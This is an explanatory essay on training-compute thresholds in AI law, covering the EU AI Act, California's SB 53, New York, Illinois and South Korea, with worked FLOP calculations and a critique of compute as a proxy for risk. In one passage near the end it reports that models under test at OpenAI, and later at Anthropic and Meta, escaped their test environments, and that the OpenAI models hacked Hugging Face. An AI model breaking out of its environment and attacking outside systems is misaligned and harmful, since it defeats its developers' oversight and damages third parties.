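# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and their effects on neighbouring practices

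## What training compute is and which laws draw a line on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have written training-compute thresholds into law. Developers have light duties or none for a model below the threshold, but for one above it they may have to test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents to a public office. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26, ten times as much.

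The laws are meant to cover the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, opens with findings about tracking the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The laws use compute as an easily measured proxy for two things that are hard to measure: what a model can do and how much harm it could cause.

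### Counting the operations

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in the chain are the model's parameters, and training means adjusting them. The computer reads a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), compares the prediction with the real text, and calculates how to change each parameter to improve later predictions. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Computers hold the numbers in a format called floating point, which resembles scientific notation, so each multiplication or addition is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

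Training compute is a total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine performs them. The two relate as distance does to speed. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used both, as the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with the minimum capacity, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs achieve well under their chips' theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take 29 days.

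Some commentators confuse total operations with operations per second. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second. A machine that fast would need tens of billions of the chips that developers now train on, and it would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in one second. The Korean threshold is a cumulative total, as the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly states.

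Nobody counts the operations one at a time. For language models the usual estimate, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues set out in a 2020 paper on how such models improve with scale, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the model. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. It then runs backwards through the model to find out how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result, and that costs about twice as much, another 4.

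Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model falls just below the EU's main line. With 17 trillion tokens the sum is

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

and the model falls above it. The crossing point lies at about 16.7 trillion tokens. To go on from there to 10^26, the developer could raise parameters and tokens together by a factor of a little over three each, to roughly 316 billion parameters and 53 trillion tokens.

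The estimate is rough because it leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing the tokens of a long document with one another. For a model this close to the line, the counting method may determine which side it falls on. The formula also assumes a "dense" model, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of the parameters. For those, N is the number of parameters active per token, so a model with a trillion parameters in total can take about as much compute to train on a given text as a dense one with 50 billion. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on training compute.

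### The lines as of December 2026

Two of the eight thresholds in the table are defunct. They matter because later laws adopted their 10^26 figure and, in California's case, much else.

| Law | Line (total operations) | Revenue or cost test | What crossing it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Above 10^23, as an indication | None | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
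| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None | Notice to the Commission; testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Same dates |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26; from 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100m; fine-tuning cost above $10m | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, ban on release at unreasonable risk | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
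| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500m for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Much as SB 53, with faster incident reports and a filing with the state | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Above 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Much as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |
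| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | None | Risk management, user protection, reports to the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; ministry promised a temporary suspension of fines |

The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's text mentions only floating-point operations. The American wording is slightly broader because some chips can do part of a model's arithmetic in integers, which are whole numbers.

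### The European Union's two figures

The EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The Act gives no compute figure for this category, but the European Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model meets the "indicative criterion" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's experts had looked at eight models, with training compute between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is near the lower end of their sample.

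The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22. The tenfold increase to 10^23 within a few months suggests how much judgement goes into such a figure. The threshold is also only an indication, since a model that only transcribes speech could pass 10^23 without being general-purpose in any ordinary sense.

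Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they trained on.

The heavier duties fall on systemic-risk models. The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, and it must keep a public list of the models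 it treats as systemic-risk.

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties to the general ones. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models. It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

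These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the figure, but the Commission had not committed to one. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation meant to simplify the Act's application, but kept the presumption at 10^25.

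### 10^26 in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. It required companies to report to the Department of Commerce when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the training, the security of the trained model's parameters and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because such models are much smaller and the concern was that they could help people design pathogens. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

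California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a cost test, so a model was covered only if its training compute would also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For a run of 10^26 operations, $100 million works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once the market price fell below that, a run of that size would not have been covered, and the cost test would have determined which models were. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, that is, trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

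Before training began, the bill required the developer to be able to shut the model down fully, protect it against theft, and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer also needed an independent audit every year and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", a term that covered mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts. Their report led to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

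The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), rightly calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 replaced the cost test on the model with a revenue test on the company, so the law has two tiers.

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Starting a training run that is meant to go that far is enough. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Every frontier developer must:

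- publish a short transparency report with each new model, stating among other things its release date, its languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk;
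- leave safety staff free to report dangers to the authorities without retaliation.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It has more duties than other frontier developers. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, in which it explains how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what it does then, how it guards the model's parameters, and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks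 from internal use.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk counts only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

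SB 53 says almost nothing about what a framework must achieve. A developer has to explain how it approaches a risk and then do what it wrote. The committee's list of amendments shows that bargaining loosened the bill. The amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a planned requirement for independent audits.

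New York's legislature first paired 10^26 with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, so descriptions of the law from 2025 give the wrong tests. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions nearly word for word but differs elsewhere. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, against California's 15 days. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. Accredited New York universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers. A company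 above 10^26 with revenue below $500 million therefore has duties under the Act but does not face these fines.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed what Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes as the first state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. It also uses California's definitions, though the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on the legislature's website has lost a superscript and reads "1026 integer or floating-point operations" instead of 10²⁶. An auditor with no financial stake in the developer must check each year whether the developer has complied, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier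 AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement to file with the state and the whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

### South Korea's line

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree designates systems trained with at least 10^26 cumulative operations as "high-performance AI". According to Cooley, operators of these systems may have to maintain a risk-management plan and user-protection measures throughout the system's life and report on how they carry these out.

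South Korean officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The claim is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had already applied for more than five months. Enforcement has been deliberately lenient. The science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

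### Four jobs for one number

Depending on the law, a training-compute threshold can define who is covered, trigger a report, create a presumption, or cap an activity.

California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 operations to define who is covered, and South Korea uses its own figure in the same way. Under the three state laws, a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is, regardless of what either can do or how harmless it is. The laws then divide covered companies into two tiers by revenue, but revenue alone does not bring a company under them. California's legislature recognised that this leaves a gap, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

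Executive Order 14110 used its compute thresholds to trigger reports. A company above 10^26 operations had to tell the government what it was doing, but the reporting rule did not require it to make the model safer. A somewhat inaccurate threshold does less harm when used this way, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary report or a missing one. The EU's 10^25 threshold also triggers a report, the two-week notice.

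The EU's 10^25 threshold, though, mainly creates a presumption. The law infers a model's capability from its training compute, and the provider can contest that inference. The Commission can also reach the same conclusion about a model below the threshold, using other evidence. Compute therefore determines the starting position and who has to argue against it. The 10^23 figure is weaker still, since it is only one sign among others that a model is general-purpose.

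No law in the table caps training by forbidding anyone to train a model beyond a set number of operations. So far, such caps exist only in proposals, chiefly for international treaties. The New York and Illinois laws come closest in form, because both forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, not how the model behaves. SB 1047 would have banned the release of some models because of unreasonable risk, and its compute threshold only determined whose models the ban could apply to.

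## The argument for using compute, premise by premise

The fullest defence of compute thresholds comes from two overlapping groups of researchers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, wrote from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, when the American executive order and the EU AI Act were the main examples. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, later made the case at greater length for lawyers. Lennart Heim is an author of both, so their agreement counts for less than it would between strangers. Put together, the argument runs like this:

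1. A model trained with more compute tends to be more capable.
2. A more capable model can do more harm.
3. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure.
4. Only a few developers can afford to reach a high line, so the law leaves everybody else alone.
5. Compute is therefore a sound first filter for finding the models that a regulator should look at. It is not a final test of risk, and it should not settle by itself what a developer has to do.

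The conclusion also depends on how compute compares with the alternatives. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of a model's capabilities track risk better than compute does, but such tests are harder to carry out and can't be run until the model exists. So a critic who shows that compute is a poor measure of danger still has to name a better one that a regulator could know as early and as easily.

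### Rules and standards

The argument draws on an old question in legal theory, which is whether a law should state exactly what it covers or leave the details to officials and courts. A law that states exactly what it covers, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, is called a rule. A standard uses a general phrase, such as a ban on driving faster than is reasonable, and its details are worked out case by case. Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, gave the distinction its best-known economic form in a 1992 article. He distinguished the two by when someone works out the law's content. The legislature does this in advance for a rule, so everyone can read the answer. For a standard, much of the work is left until a case comes up, and the parties, their lawyers and the court may have to repeat it for each new case.

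This makes the choice partly a matter of counting. If R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them to one case, the rule is cheaper over n cases when

R + n × r < S + n × s

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a legislature spends $2 million more on research and bargaining to agree on a compute threshold than to write "models with dangerous capabilities" into law. Suppose also that judging whether one model is dangerous costs $500,000 more than adding up its training compute. The two approaches then cost the same for four models, and the threshold is cheaper for more than four.

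But r and s have to include the cost of mistakes, and if the rule's mistakes are costly enough, a standard can be the better choice however many cases there are. In the usual trade-off, a bright-line rule is cheap to apply, and a company can predict the result months before a training run, but the rule fits some cases badly. A standard fits better but costs more to apply. Kaplow added that a rule need not be crude, since a legislature can make one as detailed as it likes. A compute threshold is crude because it depends on a single fact.

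Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within its purpose. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is both. It is over-inclusive for a new model that matches the training compute and abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates. Such a model would now be far behind what anyone can download for free, but the EU would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

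DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and it did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests. If lawmakers were right to worry about GPT-4 in 2023, they had the same reason to worry about DeepSeek-V3 less than two years later, but the EU's presumption did not apply to it because it fell below the threshold.

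Kaplow's counting also supports a mixed design. Thousands of companies, laboratories and hobbyists train models, and nobody could assess them all individually. But only a few models cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and a careful assessment adds little to a bill of that size. So it makes sense to use a rule to pick out those few and then judge them by a standard. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this. The EU follows the same pattern by presuming that models above its compute threshold meet the standard of "high impact capabilities", while the American state laws rely on the rule alone.

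### From compute to capability

The evidence that more compute makes models better comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls roughly as compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction.

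The curve is smooth, with no step at 10^25 or 10^26. The formula gives losses about 1 percent apart for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, though the two fall on opposite sides of California's threshold.

The link between loss and what a model can do is looser. Heim and Koessler say the two "tend to correlate". Pistillo and colleagues say performance follows compute "with occasional surprising leaps". This is awkward for a threshold, since a leap may come just below it as easily as just above it.

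Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed the premise in 2024. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon be obsolete, and that lawmakers had little evidence for the numbers they chose. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what a threshold is for and describes existing laws inaccurately.

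They concede, though, that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain, so a low threshold may catch too much and a high one too little. Hooker's argument seems stronger on this point. An arbitrary legal threshold is defensible only if people agree on the range it should fall in. The voting age can be set at 18 even though nobody thinks that people become competent to vote overnight, but the compute thresholds in the EU and the American states are a factor of ten apart.

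Another difficulty is that developers now get much of a model's ability from what they do after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. The scaling laws did not cover fine-tuning, and other firms might fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep re-measuring it. Yet the same passage cites estimates that such enhancements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a step that adds 1 percent to the compute can improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase would, the compute total fails to reflect an important source of the model's ability.

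OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how large the effect can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

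SB 53 and the EU AI Act both include later training in the compute total, against Heim and Koessler's advice. That was probably the right choice, because some developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than anyone did in 2024. But it solves only part of the problem, because later training can make a model much more capable while adding little to the total.

### How fast a fixed line ages

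Algorithmic progress means improvements in method, such as better data, model designs and training procedures, that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In 2025, Ho and others used a statistical method that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and estimated a higher rate of progress that was broadly consistent with the earlier work.

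The GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 totals provide a rough check on Ho's central figure. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and appeared 21 months later, which works out to a fall of a little under threefold a year. That is close to Ho's figure, and it understates the progress because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

It is easy to work out what this does to a fixed line. If the compute needed halves every h months, then after t months it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/h). A tenfold fall takes 3.32 halvings. Executive Order 14110 dates from October 2023, 38 months before December 2026:

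| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10^26 run of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 17 months | about 5 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months | about 4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 47 months | about 1.5 × 10^25 |

At the central rate, a developer today can reproduce the kind of model the order targeted with less than half the compute of the EU's lower threshold. A model trained just under the 10^26 threshold today is about as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023, which is 27 times the threshold. The compute needed for a given ability would fall almost fivefold in the eighteen months between the signing of the Illinois act in July 2026 and the start of its audits in January 2028.

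These sums extrapolate a trend from data that ended in 2023, and the trend may have become steeper since. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these figures. Until early 2026 the logarithm of perplexity, a common way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

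OpenAI's figures do not show how much of the sevenfold speed-up on this scale comes from better efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Some people close to the data attribute a good part of the speed-up to efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute, because "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research appears to be gains in compute efficiency. If the halving time has dropped from eight months to four, a tenfold fall now takes about 13 months.

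Heim and Koessler foresaw the problem and expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, so that regulators could adjust the threshold over time. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024. But they also assumed that regulators would make those adjustments, and the EU kept its 2024 figure when it amended the Act in July 2026.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took considerably less.

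The next day, the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the rest of the post in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to this summary, McCandlish concluded that compute does not track the advance of the frontier as well as people expected, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research, but wants regulators to look beyond the size of a single run, to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

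When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their figures. AI companies usually keep their training-compute totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them had a drawback.

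A frontier developer has therefore built frontier models with less compute than the threshold lawmakers set to identify them. This matters considerably in California because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, most of SB 53's requirements apply only when the company and the model are both above their thresholds. Anthropic can count as a frontier developer because of one very large model and still have no duty to publish a transparency report for a smaller one that is nearly as good. The disclosure is a much weaker objection to the EU's threshold, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold but at five times the EU's.

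McCandlish's post gave no total for any model, did not list the models that fell below the line, and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish clarified in a follow-up post that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It remains unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which should count according to a recital of the EU AI Act, and how Anthropic treats a new model that continues the training of an old one.

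In a reply to backslashN, the outside commenter Vladimir Nesov thought that the models below the 10^26 threshold were some versions of Claude Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8. Nesov also thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's more powerful Mythos and Fable models being above it. If so, the models below the threshold advanced the frontier when they were released, but the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models. That would make the statement much less damaging to the case for the threshold. Nesov also guessed that the training methods of 2026 need only about a third as much compute for the same result. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations with the older methods would then need 10^26, which is right at the threshold.

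According to a note reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute of the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have grown almost thirteenfold between Sonnet 3.7's release in February 2025 and December 2026. Most of Anthropic's models for the year nevertheless stayed below the threshold.

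McCandlish's supporting example is less convincing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require anyone to report the hack, and McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 line. OpenAI diagnosed a different gap and asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That could refer to how serious an incident has to be and have nothing to do with compute. If OpenAI is right, a line at 10^25 would not have brought the hack under the law either.

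### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give several reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. Many abilities are dual-use, so a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. A model that pursues the wrong goal can do more damage if it is more competent. More people also use and rely on a capable model, so its failures have greater consequences. The events of July 2026 are consistent with this view. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days, and all three companies build advanced models.

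But harm depends on more than a model's capability. It also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well people can defend themselves. Two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one is available to everybody and the other only to a few vetted laboratories. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of malicious actors, and society's ability to cope with attacks, as reasons why a threshold might have to move even if the technology did not change.

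The connection is weakest for specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for biological models, so its drafters evidently did not believe that one figure could represent danger in every field. Heim and Koessler leave most dangers from specialised low-compute models to other laws. Pistillo and colleagues likewise say that compute does not track all AI risks. Both papers are about large-scale harm, but much ordinary harm, such as fraud or discrimination in hiring, does not require a large model.

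The premise is therefore plausible as a tendency among general-purpose models of the same period. But nobody has shown how much danger rises with compute, such as whether ten times the compute means twice the danger, so the correlation is of little help to a legislature that has to put a number in a statute.

### Measuring, checking and knowing early

This is where compute has its clearest advantage. A developer knows how many parameters it plans to use and how much text it has, so it can estimate the total before it switches anything on. It can also count from the hardware side. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. In a week that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. To reach 10^26 in ten weeks would take

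10^26 ÷ (10 × 1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 53,000 chips

running flat out, or about 130,000 at a more realistic 40 percent of their maximum. A cloud company that rents out that many chips will have records of it, and those records let an outsider check the developer's figure without learning how the model works.

Heim and Koessler admit that there is no standard method of counting training compute, but say that the details of the method are not critical when compute is growing fourfold a year. At that rate compute doubles every six months, so a twofold difference between methods would change the date when a growing developer crosses the threshold by only half a year. This argument was reasonable when each generation of models was far larger than the last. If many good models are now trained with somewhat less than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's are, a twofold difference can determine whether the law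 ever applies to a model.

Outsiders have also found training compute harder to check in practice than in theory. Before McCandlish's post, Nesov had estimated from the number and speed of the chips that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Afterwards Nesov halved the assumed number of chips, from roughly 50,000 to 25,000, and changed the assumed number format. The same chip does more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so anyone who estimates compute from hardware has to know which format the developer used. Nesov was well informed, but the first estimate was apparently too high by a factor of three or more. A regulator could verify the figure from the developer's or the cloud company's records, but would have to demand them.

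Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer that uses less compute to escape the law gets a weaker model, which poses less risk. They add that this holds if the model design and training algorithm stay the same.

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, has pointed to a weakness here, which is that developers have their own reasons to cut compute, whatever the law says. Compute is one of their largest costs, and a company that finds a way to train the same model with half as many chips will do so. The model then falls below the threshold without any attempt at evasion. Heim and Koessler treat such gains as progress rather than circumvention. That fairly describes the developer's motives, but the regulator still loses track of the model. However, a developer that wants a small model because small models are cheap to run may train it on far more text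 than it otherwise would, which increases the total compute.

### Few developers reach the line

Because chips cost money, a compute threshold is also roughly a spending threshold. Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, count this as a merit because it spares universities and small companies. Whether the cost falls on so few firms is a separate question. The premise held up well at first for the 10^26 threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts put only a few models above it in October 2025.

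Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, a survey by a research institute that collects data on AI, counted 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. The number above any fixed threshold will also grow as long as chips get cheaper, and more and more of those models will be unremarkable. Heim and Koessler see this growth as a reason to raise thresholds over time. At the same time, algorithmic progress is a reason to lower them, because it allows some of the best models to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

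Lawmakers could take a small number of companies above the compute threshold as a sign that they had correctly targeted the few capable of building dangerous systems. After McCandlish's disclosure, the number might equally be small because those companies have learned to build such systems with less compute.

The cost of a training run has also become a worse guide to the size of the company behind it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that took many operations to develop, because researchers had to train large models to test them, from methods that took few operations but a lot of hardware at once. In either case, a rich laboratory can spend heavily on experiments and then spend little on training the final model. If the law counts only the compute used to train the final model, a model built on billions of dollars' worth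 of research can look like the work of a small company.

### How good a filter has to be

Defenders answer nearly all of these objections by pointing out that they proposed compute only as a filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk, and that a filter need not be exact. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to give regulators visibility into potentially dangerous models and to make companies spend money on understanding them. They would allow precautionary measures for models above the threshold, as long as developers could drop them once they proved unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want a mechanism for updating it.

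When crossing a compute threshold leads only to a report and an evaluation, the reply answers much of the criticism that thresholds catch the wrong models. Doctors accept many false alarms from a screening test because a second test can identify them. In the same way, if a harmless model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer notifies the Commission, argues that the model is an exception, and loses some time and legal fees.

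This reply is weaker against under-inclusion, because a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets a second test. Suppose 100 models come out in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that flags 30, including all ten, is crude but useful, though the regulator wastes effort on the other 20. If a filter flags only six models and all are dangerous, it looks precise but misses four. Efficiency gains make a fixed threshold more likely to miss dangerous models, which is the error McCandlish described.

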